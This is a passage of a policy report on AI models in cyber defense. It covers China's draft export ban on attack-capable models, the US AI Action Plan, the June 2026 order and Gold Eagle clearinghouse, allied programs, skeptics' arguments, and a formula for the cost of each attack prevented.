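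China has proposed the strictest rule. In October, its commerce ministry published a draft export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad. Charles Li of the research organization TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats cyber skill as a strategic asset. This fits a July prediction by Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor, in Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that if governments considered Mythos-level models risky, China would not want them to be open either.

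Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, have already moved in that direction. Ding and Anderson mention no similar step by DeepSeek, whose models are particularly popular with hackers.

Western developers are divided too. France's Mistral still champions open models. Meta had stepped back from them by July, according to Dawn, but released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August. Google DeepMind, which publishes the Gemma models, signed an open letter against regulating open weights. OpenAI also signed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied in private for limits on Chinese open models. Both companies face price pressure from those models, so lawmakers should ask them for test results that outsiders can reproduce.

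The final wording of China's rule may matter more to defenders everywhere than any of these positions. Developers publish weights on websites that people in any country can use, so the rule needs to state whether publishing counts as exporting. It also needs to include a test for whether a model is attack-capable, or developers will have to guess which of their strong coding models it covers.

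## Organizing the effort through national strategies

Besides setting export rules like China's, governments can influence who gains from AI hacking skills by testing models, warning operators, paying for repairs, and getting strong models to organizations that AI companies have little reason to serve. In a national strategy, a government chooses which of these jobs to take on and assigns each to an agency.

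### Jobs that companies leave undone

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what company programs such as Project Glasswing leave out. One gap is small operators, which OpenAI plans to reach through firms that manage security for many customers. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that this plan shifts much of the oversight to those firms, whose remote-management tools criminals already abuse. A government could vet such firms before paying them to protect a hospital.

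Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which power plants a hostile state has been scouting, and so which ones need help first.

Many agencies also run software that they wrote or commissioned for their own use. Neither Glasswing's members nor open-source volunteers maintain that code, so the government has to find and fix the flaws itself. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* adds work that earns little profit, such as shared testing methods, training for local staff, and free services like CISA's network scans.

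### The AI Action Plan, action by action

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls AI an excellent defensive tool for infrastructure owners with little money, but none of the eight actions in its cyber passages gives those owners such a tool. Most of the actions are about protecting AI systems themselves from attack.

| Action | Lead | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a center for sharing AI threat information (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | Still under discussion in February; no launch appears to have followed |
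| Advise companies on flaws in AI systems | Homeland Security | Unclear, though the standards agency NIST has adapted its general security framework to AI |
| Tell companies about AI flaws that agencies know of | None named | Unclear |
| Refine the military's rules and toolkits for AI | Defense Department | Unclear |
| Publish a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence's office | Unclear |
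| Add AI to the standards and kits of incident response teams | NIST | Unclear |
| Add AI to CISA's incident response playbooks | None named, though the playbooks belong to CISA | Unclear |
| Encourage responsible sharing of information on AI flaws | Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office, with four other offices | Related talks in November |

Many entries are unclear partly because the plan sets no deadlines for these actions. An agency told to "continue to refine" a framework can always say it is doing so. The plan's section on testing models is easier to check because it puts CAISI in charge, and CAISI has published results, including its September assessment of GLM-5.3.

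The sharing center has moved slowly. In February, Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

Sharing threat information also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange it with each other and the government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress at first revived it only until January 30, 2026. As of November, it was due to expire again in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. FDD (2026), another think tank, reports that when experts warned in 2025 that sharing would stop, some companies said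 they would continue and others declined to answer. Companies had also lost the legal protection for joint meetings with the government, and in February they still did not know whether a planned replacement would restore it.

### The June 2026 order and Gold Eagle

The White House's March 2026 *Cyber Strategy for America* promised to "swiftly implement AI-enabled cyber tools," as quoted in the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. On June 2, President Trump turned parts of that aim into tasks with deadlines in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

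The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian agencies and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. The Action Plan had left out the second task. CISA issued its directive on patching deadlines that month, but it binds only federal agencies.

The order gave Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for AI companies. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order prohibits using any of this as a mandatory license.

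Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from CISA and the NSA. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle handles a report.

1. AI companies, infrastructure operators or others submit a flaw, usually one that a model found.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates.
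3. It discloses the flaw to the software's maker through VINCE, a reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used.
4. It passes validated information to operators and agencies so that they can install the fix.

Under Gold Eagle, government and industry engineers are supposed to decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them, according to a White House official in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). That could save maintainers a lot of time, because different searches often find the same flaws, as OpenAI's Linux run suggested. But if the engineers mostly check reports and seldom write fixes, Gold Eagle will mostly add to maintainers' work.

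Companies also have to be willing to take part, which GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes as the main condition for success. One reason they may hesitate is that the NSA is involved, and US intelligence agencies have sometimes kept zero-days for their own operations. CSIS recommends that the government not withhold any flaws it discovers while reviewing new models, since Chinese developers could find the same ones within months. A public promise to apply that rule to Gold Eagle would have little downside and might bring in more reports.

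The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) doubts that any government clearinghouse will work. It argues that companies stay away because existing government systems do not give them timely, usable warnings, and that their fear of antitrust law is unfounded. The antitrust point is fair, since US regulators have long said that genuine security sharing is legal, but the 2015 law also covers other legal risks, such as breaking wiretapping rules while monitoring a network. Gold Eagle could answer the complaint about slow warnings by publishing how many days pass between a report, a warning and a fix. The White House has not named the participating companies, so outsiders cannot judge the program's reach.

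### CISA's shrinking place

The order gives CISA a part in nearly everything that affects small operators but provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations," and the budget office only had to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws. OpenAI, by comparison, has committed $1 billion, so a small utility may get help sooner from a vendor than from its government.

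Staffing is also a problem. CSIS describes "unprecedented upheaval" in the federal cyber workforce in recent years, and the officials who ran CISA's Secure by Design program have left. The order directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring routes for security specialists, which could help if agencies have the budget to hire them.

CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, Geller reported in November (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to get operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA already deals with many of those operators, so a task force without it would have to rebuild some of the same relationships.

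The council of federal security chiefs has formed a group on AI security governance and is trying to speed up the replacement of old edge devices, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. This work helps federal agencies, but not the utilities and clinics outside the federal government.

### What allies do differently

The table compares governments on five jobs, by what they have done or required rather than what they have promised.

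| Job | United States | United Kingdom | European Union and its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Classified NSA tests; CAISI publishes some results | AISI tests models and publishes many results | Developers of the riskiest models must test them |
| Warning defenders | CISA's exploited-flaw list, Gold Eagle | NCSC advice, such as installing fixes within hours | Makers must report exploited flaws |
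| Paying for repair and protection | $40 million health program; no new money in the June order | Funding for memory-safe chips | Germany pays open-source maintainers |
| Duties on makers | Mostly voluntary | Law for consumer devices | Cyber Resilience Act, with its main duties from December 2027 |
| Access to company models | Up to 30 days early, if the developer agrees | AISI tests some models before release | ENISA and agencies in France, Germany and Poland use OpenAI's |

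The British approach to testing has an advantage for defenders outside government because AISI publishes results. In December, anyone could read that two models could take over a hardened network, and the NCSC could base public advice on those results. A classified NSA result may be more detailed, but a hospital's security contractor can't read it. The EU relies more on law, which applies even to makers that would never join a voluntary program.

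### Company models in allied hands

OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, ENISA, and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses them to protect civilian infrastructure, aiming to find flaws and test fixes faster while the country is under constant cyberattack. OpenAI also supported a 2026 exercise by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, where participants built AI agents and worked alongside them in simulated operations.

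These accounts come from OpenAI, which is selling the product, and they vary in how much they prove.

The strongest example is from Poland, where the national response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, which attackers often target. Its researchers tested the flaws on real devices and reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes prevented the attacks it had observed. Whether router owners have installed the fixes is a separate question.

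ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four have published fixes. For France, Germany and Ukraine, OpenAI reports access or planned uses but no results. For NATO, it gives a figure of up to 300 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per month, which measures consumption, not how many flaws NATO fixed. In OpenAI's announcement, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, the head of NATO's communications agency, Dylan Browne, said that NATO would study its usage and costs to compare competing products. NATO should also record fixes, because it can't tell from usage and costs alone which model protects it best.

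Allies that build their defenses around one American company's models could also lose access to those models overnight, as the June export directive showed, though the US government later lifted it. A second supplier, or an open model kept ready on the agency's own machines, would limit the damage.

### Proposals that go further

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council to lead a joint task force that decides which networks need strong models most. The budget office would have each agency list the programs that could use these models. The government would then negotiate agreements with AI companies to give agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to their models, including future ones.

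The agreements would also cover cheaper models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare relying heavily on it to firing multimillion-dollar missiles at cheap drones. A defender could use a small model for daily checks and save the expensive one for the most important code.

The plan also has agencies search their own custom software for vulnerabilities, and has CISA and the NSA test AI agents that try to break into federal networks. If the agents work, CISA could offer the same testing to states and utilities. For equipment that operators cannot easily shut down to patch, national laboratories would help build tools that recommend other protections. Federal agencies would benefit first, and hospitals and utilities would benefit later, but only if CISA has the staff to extend the service. AI companies would gain a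 large customer.

The CSIS strategy puts more weight on Congress and on government purchasing. CSIS wants Congress to require, or at least reward, searches for flaws, and to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and utilities. The budget office would apply a security baseline to all software the government buys, starting six months after agencies agree on the criteria. A new federally funded research center would collect data on breaches and publish trends every quarter. CSIS also supports a 30-day review of new models but would make it mandatory for those trained with more than a set amount of computing, whereas the June order keeps it voluntary.

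Small operators would gain most if Congress provided the money. Large software companies would gain influence, because CSIS suggests that Glasswing's members help write the purchasing baseline. Google is a member, and its charitable arm, Google.org, funded the CSIS report. The idea may still be sound, because these companies know what a strong model can find, but smaller suppliers should have a say before the government uses the baseline to decide who can sell to it.

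**OpenAI's blueprint.** In October 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It calls on governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. Governments would also help modernize defenses and strengthen public institutions, including those that test models before release. It also blames long-standing problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

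OpenAI would have to meet these duties too, which gives the proposal some credibility. The company would also benefit, because defenders would need the kind of AI tools it sells, and because duties on hosting companies would apply to firms that rent out rival open-weight models. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by requiring a result, such as fixing serious flaws within a set time, and letting operators choose their tools.

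### How to tell whether a strategy will work

A strategy can fail because no agency is responsible for a task, nobody funds it, or nobody measures whether it made systems safer. Readers can check the strategy document for all three problems before any results exist.

| Document | Owner | Deadline | Money | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, cyber actions | For most | None | None | None |
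| June 2026 order | For every task | 30 or 60 days, mostly for setting things up | Existing funds only | None |
| IAPS access scheme | For most steps | None | No amount | None |
| CSIS strategy | For the main steps | For purchasing rules and model reviews | Asks Congress, no amount | Quarterly data on breaches |

The order clearly improves on the Action Plan because its deadlines let anyone see which agencies are late. But an agency could meet every deadline without fixing a single security flaw in a rural hospital's systems. The order calls for CISA to "facilitate access" for such places, which CISA could arguably do with a sign-up form on a web page.

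A national strategy could set goals that outsiders can check. For example, using invented numbers, it could commit CISA to helping 500 rural hospitals find and fix serious flaws in their internet-facing systems by July 2027, at $40,000 each, or $20 million in total. CISA would publish how many hospitals took part and what share of the flaws remained open after 30 days. Officials would then know which agency to contact, how much money to ask Congress for and how to tell whether the program had failed.

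Assigning a task to too many agencies can be as bad as assigning it to none. The Action Plan's last cyber action has three lead agencies and four more offices to coordinate with, so each can reasonably wait for another to start. When several agencies share a task, the document should name the one that decides when they disagree. The order does this for model testing, where three agencies build the process together but the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models it covers.

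## The case that these measures cannot change the balance

A national strategy can give every task an owner, a deadline and funding and still fail if its measures do not make successful attacks rarer. Skeptics doubt that they will, for several reasons. Much of the evidence on how attacks begin comes from 2025, before attackers or defenders had the strongest models.

### Attackers will soon have the same models

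Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year in cyber skill, so any head start for defenders is short. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tests whether models can find flaws in compiled programs and take over a simulated Windows network. Sanabria (2026), a security practitioner, reports in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that only Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra had full marks on the network test by mid-September, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 sometimes completed it. Booz Allen expects every model to pass both tests within six months. Sanabria points out that the firm gave no costs and probably had nobody defending the network, so a pass doesn't mean a model can break into any real company.

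However, the balance can shift even when attackers and defenders have the same tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that more investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A program that nobody changes has a limited number of flaws. Attackers can use only the ones that defenders have missed, and a thorough enough search misses few.

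A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them, and defenders fix a share c of the flaws they find before anyone attacks.

flaws attackers can use = N × p × (1 − c × p)

For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Defenders fix | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
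| Everything they find | 90 | 250 | 90 |
| Half of what they find | 95 | 375 | 495 |
| One in eight | 99 | 469 | 799 |

The formula implies that if defenders fix every flaw they find, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, but if they fix half or less, better models help only attackers. About one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects are known to be fixed, while Mozilla has fixed most or all of the flaws AI found in Firefox. The formula is too pessimistic where both sides use similar models and find the same flaws, because each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have found. It is too optimistic about software that changes every week, because new code brings new flaws.

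A temporary lead can therefore permanently improve the security of old code, because flaws that defenders fix during the lead stay fixed when attackers get the model. In new code, developers have to keep searching for flaws before each release. Memory-safe languages, secure default settings and the removal of exposed devices help defenders even without a lead. So does memory-safe hardware, though Calif's attack on Apple's protection suggests that a strong model can help experts get around it.

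### Most attackers do not need new flaws

Criminals look for the easiest way to make money. Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers have little reason to use a model to find new flaws because years-old ones still work so well. Many attackers don't need a software flaw at all. The table compares how breaches began according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers break-ins that Google's incident responders investigated in 2025.

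| How attackers got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| A made-up story, often by phone | 6% | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another group already had | Not given | 10% |

IBM puts exploitation higher, at 40 percent, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Even so, 60 to 70 percent of intrusions began some other way. None of the measures in this report would stop a caller from persuading a help desk to reset an employee's password, a tactic Mandiant saw one criminal group use repeatedly.

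Most exploited flaws are also already public when attacks begin. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, and attackers used 23 percent of them on or before the day the CVE was published. If breaches followed the same pattern, zero-days would account for about 7 percent of breaches (0.31 × 0.23). For the other exploited flaws, owners needed to install a fix or take the system offline, and finding the flaw sooner would have helped less.

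The 7 percent figure is probably too low, because a single zero-day can hit many organizations. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. VulnCheck (2026) reported that 56.4 percent of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already using them. Better searches for flaws by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft could have prevented a lot of harm, but not all of it. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the April 2025 patch, but six more used it after the patch was available.

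Exploitation is also becoming a more common way for attackers to get in. Verizon put its share at 20 percent a year earlier, when stolen credentials were still the leading method. Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in how Verizon counts, since it now lists pretexting (deceiving people with made-up stories) separately.

This argument applies mainly to early access and AI searches. It is a reason to favor measures aimed at known flaws and weak passwords, such as patching deadlines, bans on shared default passwords, and taking devices off the internet. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, found that 62 percent of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required neither a click by the victim nor a stolen password. Disconnecting a system keeps strangers from exploiting such flaws on it.

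### Fixes arrive late and show attackers where to look

Verizon found that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's exploited-flaw list in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. An organization that went from 100 flaws to 150 would have fixed 38 in the first year and 39 in the second, leaving 62 open and then 111. This calculation is rough because it combines different kinds of average, but it suggests that organizations have a fairly fixed capacity to install updates. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem, with reports of flaws rising while repairs stagnate.

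AI probably did not cause that rise. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding. But AI will probably add to the load, because every flaw it helps defenders find becomes another update to install.

Each update also points attackers to the flaw it fixes. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much weaker model than today's, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the CVE descriptions and the projects' histories of code changes. VulnCheck's data record when evidence of attacks first appeared.

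| First evidence of an attack | 884 flaws first exploited in 2025 | 495 flaws first exploited in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication of the CVE | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days to 80, but the share of flaws exploited by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in early 2026. Among those flaws, a larger share were first attacked after publication rather than before it. In six months of 2026, attackers began using 75 flaws in the month after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. This shift is the best support in the data for the claim that disclosure helps attackers, although half a year is a short period.

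*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a much more alarming figure, a mean time to exploitation of −7 days, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch. A few long-running zero-days can produce such a mean. If attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though nine of the ten flaws had a patch available before they were exploited. Faster patching would help with those nine but not with the tenth.

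More disclosure has not brought a matching rise in attacks so far. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in the two previous years, while the number of new CVEs grew 45 percent in six months. Mosk found a similar pattern at the Glasswing firms. The size of the gap depends on the source, though, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts the growth in disclosures at only 8 percent.

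Some measures avoid the problem entirely, such as disconnecting devices and preventing memory errors before release, because they give attackers no patch to study.

### The weakest organizations gain nothing

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. Many have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and had better targets. Cheaper attacks would end that protection, as Meserole also told Congress. These organizations may then all try to hire security staff at once, when there are already too few.

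Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures showing that weak security practice is common. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* reports that 96 percent of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. This shows that being small is not much protection, but not that smaller businesses face a higher risk than large ones, because nearly all businesses are small or medium-sized.

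Large organizations can have the same problem. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax told staff to install an urgent fix for Apache Struts, which it used to build web applications. They finished within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of its systems. A stronger model for finding new flaws would not have helped, since Equifax already knew about this one.

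Murphy and Stone accept that weak organizations benefit when the makers of browsers, phones and operating systems fix more flaws, since these organizations use the same products as everyone else. They also think AI could have found Equifax's forgotten server by keeping an inventory automatically. But they doubt whether such organizations will pay to connect these tools to their own unusual systems, which takes staff the organizations don't have.

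They therefore benefit most from measures that require almost no work from them, such as automatic updates, unique factory passwords and safer code in the products they buy. Free credits for a strong model take more work to use.

### AI creates more to defend

Companies that use AI to write more software also have more software to protect. Andrew Lohn, a researcher quoted by Murphy and Stone, expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend," though he thinks AI may also help people design safer ones. Murphy and Stone take no position on which effect will be larger.

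AI products are a new target. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count, 28, or about 6 percent, were in AI systems. Attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move further into the network. Such tools often store credentials for other services, so a flaw in one can expose those services too. Verizon also found that 45 percent of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15 percent, and that many used personal accounts that their employer may not control.

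Defenders have an advantage with new code because they can search it for flaws before release, when no customer has to install a fix. More code also doesn't have to mean more of every kind of flaw, as the fall in Android's memory-safety errors shows.

### No effect, a small effect or a temporary one

Skeptics often move from one of these conclusions to another without saying so. The spread of strong models suggests that a head start is temporary. Many intrusions use stolen passwords and known flaws, which suggests that finding new flaws has little effect on the total number of intrusions. Slow patching could mean that extra disclosures help little or even do harm. None of this shows that every measure has no effect, and a small or temporary effect may still be worthwhile.

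The figures available so far do not show which conclusion is right. VulnCheck's list implies 116 zero-days in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and Project Glasswing had been running for less than three months when the period ended. The share of zero-days was also 23.6 percent in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2026 figure may be a return to normal.

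Skeptics also point out that attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That is about the same rate as for other flaws in the period, and as with Anthropic's findings, it could also mean that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time.

A better test would compare products that received a measure with similar products that did not, over at least two years. Every six months, researchers would count the exploited flaws in each group, separating zero-days from flaws exploited after publication. Counting exploited flaws, rather than the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited, would avoid the dilution that Mosk described. Researchers would also need to use the same catalog throughout, because counts vary widely between catalogs. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint 239 and CISA 82.

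Counting exploited flaws would miss attackers who switch to stolen passwords, so researchers also need figures on total intrusions, broken down by cause and organization size. Incident responders and insurers hold much of this information.

| Conclusion | Attacked flaws in products that got the measure | Total intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The same trend as in similar products | No difference linked to the measure |
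| Small effect | Fewer, and the gap lasts | A slight fall, because attackers mostly get in by other means |
| Temporary effect | Fewer at first, then the gap closes as attackers get comparable models | A fall, then a return to the earlier trend |

If open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra appear in 2027, that year should be the most informative about early access. If the early-access firms' products still have fewer zero-days than similar products after those models appear, the firms probably removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. If the difference disappears within months, early access mostly delayed attacks. If attacks in the month after disclosure rise faster for these firms than for others, the extra disclosures are helping attackers, and the firms need to get updates installed faster before they search for more flaws.

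## Comparing what each measure buys for its cost

The tests that could settle the skeptics' questions will take years, and funders have to choose measures before then. They can roughly estimate a measure's value for money from its cost, the flaws it removes, and how attackers and users are likely to behave.

### A formula for the cost of preventing an attack

An attacked flaw is one that attackers use against somebody. For a measure that finds and fixes flaws, the estimate is

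attacked flaws prevented = F × p × i − h

- F is the number of serious flaws that the measure gets fixed.
- p is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found and used each one.
- i is the share of affected systems that install the fix in time.
- h is the number of attacked flaws the measure causes, for example by showing attackers where to look.

The cost per attacked flaw prevented is the cost of the measure divided by the net number of attacked flaws it prevents. If a $3 million program fixes 1,000 flaws, 2 percent of which would otherwise be attacked, and half the systems update in time, it prevents 10 attacked flaws. If it also causes four, the net gain is six, at $500,000 each.

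The formula uses all four quantities from the start of the report. Reach affects F, because a measure that covers more software can fix more flaws. Leakage is h, and conversion is i multiplied by the share of discovered flaws that makers fix. A longer lead time raises i by giving users more time to update.

Leakage can cancel the whole gain. Suppose p is 1 percent, half of all systems install the fix in time, and publishing it raises the chance of an attack to 2 percent. The updated half is safe, but the other half faces twice the risk, so total risk is unchanged. Publication would have to make an attack 5 times as likely to cancel the gain if 80 percent of systems installed the fix in time, but only 1.25 times as likely if 20 percent did.

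The formula leaves out severity, so a flaw in an obscure website plugin counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over a phone. It also ignores the number of victims, which can be large for a single zero-day. Nor does it account for deterrence, although some criminals may give up if attacks become more expensive. Others may switch to a different flaw, which would make the estimate too high.

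### How often attackers would find the same flaw

The hardest input to estimate is p, because outsiders rarely see flaws that attackers find and keep secret. Researchers have instead measured rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same flaw.

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organization, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of somebody else discovering a given flaw was 5.7 percent within a year and under 1 percent within 90 days. Over the life of the dataset, 40 percent became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones.

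The share of such flaws that other people find depends heavily on the period considered. At 5.7 percent a year, it would reach about a third within seven years. Ablon made the same general point in slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. The dataset was small and perhaps unusual, since a group that wants its exploits to last may avoid obvious flaws.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those reported by at least two parties.

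| Software | Flaws examined | Found by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is based on two flaws and incomplete records. The records omit the double discovery of Heartbleed, which two teams found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about three years. In Chrome, only 10 of the 195 rediscoveries came more than six months after the first report, partly because few second reports can be recorded once the maker issues a patch.

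Both studies predate AI searches, which seem to overlap more. By the end of OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, other people had already patched, prepared patches for or publicly discussed 403 of the 948 flaws (about 43 percent). The share is 38 percent if the 43 flaws whose patches were still in preparation don't count as overlap. In a trial of Anthropic's open-source scanner, 11 of 97 serious findings were duplicates. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains stable versions of the kernel, said in May that different groups were reporting the same issues within days, according to iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root*.

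Old rediscovery rates seem to be a poor guide to how easily attackers can now find the same flaws as defenders. Anthropic says many of the flaws Mythos Preview found are 10 or 20 years old. Few people can have found them in that time, or somebody would probably have reported them, but attackers with a similar model could now find them in an afternoon. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, though that probably goes too far.

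Some overlaps are not coincidences. Also in May, a developer published an attack on a Linux flaw that he had found without AI, by reading a public code change. This was five days before the agreed disclosure date for a closely related flaw called Dirty Frag, and it forced Dirty Frag's finder to disclose early. Cases like this belong in h in the formula.

Attackers also don't use every flaw they know about. Mosk found that before Project Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the member firms' disclosed flaws within a month. VulnCheck's figure for AI-assisted discoveries is 1.3 percent. These rates are only a proxy for p, because they include attacks prompted by the disclosure and miss attacks that nobody noticed.

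The rate may not hold steady either. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited in ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. ITPro reports that Google saw a similar trend in exploited flaws. Mosk and VulnCheck found no matching rise in attacks, probably partly because the sources used different catalogs and periods.

If attackers use one in ten of the flaws they find, which is a guess, RAND's yearly rate gives a p of about 0.6 percent and the Linux overlap gives about 4 percent. One percent is a reasonable middle estimate, and a cautious planner would test values from 0.1 to 10 percent.

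### The Linux search as a worked case

OpenAI's Linux run found 948 flaws at a cost of $1,279 each. If p is 1 percent and everyone installs the fixes, fixing 100 of these flaws would prevent attacks on one of them on average, at a search cost of about $128,000. The table varies p and the installation rate, and it leaves out the cost of repair.

| Chance attackers would have used the flaw | 100% install in time | 50% install | 20% install |
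|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.3 million | $2.6 million | $6.4 million |
| 1% | $128,000 | $256,000 | $640,000 |
| 10% | $12,800 | $25,600 | $64,000 |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, although the search and its price are the same in every cell. A funder would therefore learn much more from data on how many systems update, and how soon, than from more precise accounting of computing costs.

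A more realistic estimate includes the cost of repairs, which Bradley and Sastry assume is $3,000 per flaw. It also counts only 545 flaws, because others were already dealing with the remaining 403 and the run deserves little credit for those. The total cost is then about $3 million. If p is 1 percent and half the systems update, the run prevents attacks on about three flaws, at roughly $1 million each.

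The search pays for itself if p is above about 0.2 percent, assuming each attacked flaw would have caused at least one incident of average cost, which Bradley and Sastry put at $4.8 million.

Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's patches are only proposals for maintainers to assess. If maintainers accept half of them and write none of their own, the cost per attacked flaw rises even though the search cost stays the same.

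Finding flaws is getting cheaper. A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws at about $3,094 each, and by October the price had fallen by more than half. OpenAI calls even the October figure an upper bound. Repair costs have not fallen as fast, according to the developer Greg Dahlman, quoted in iTnews.

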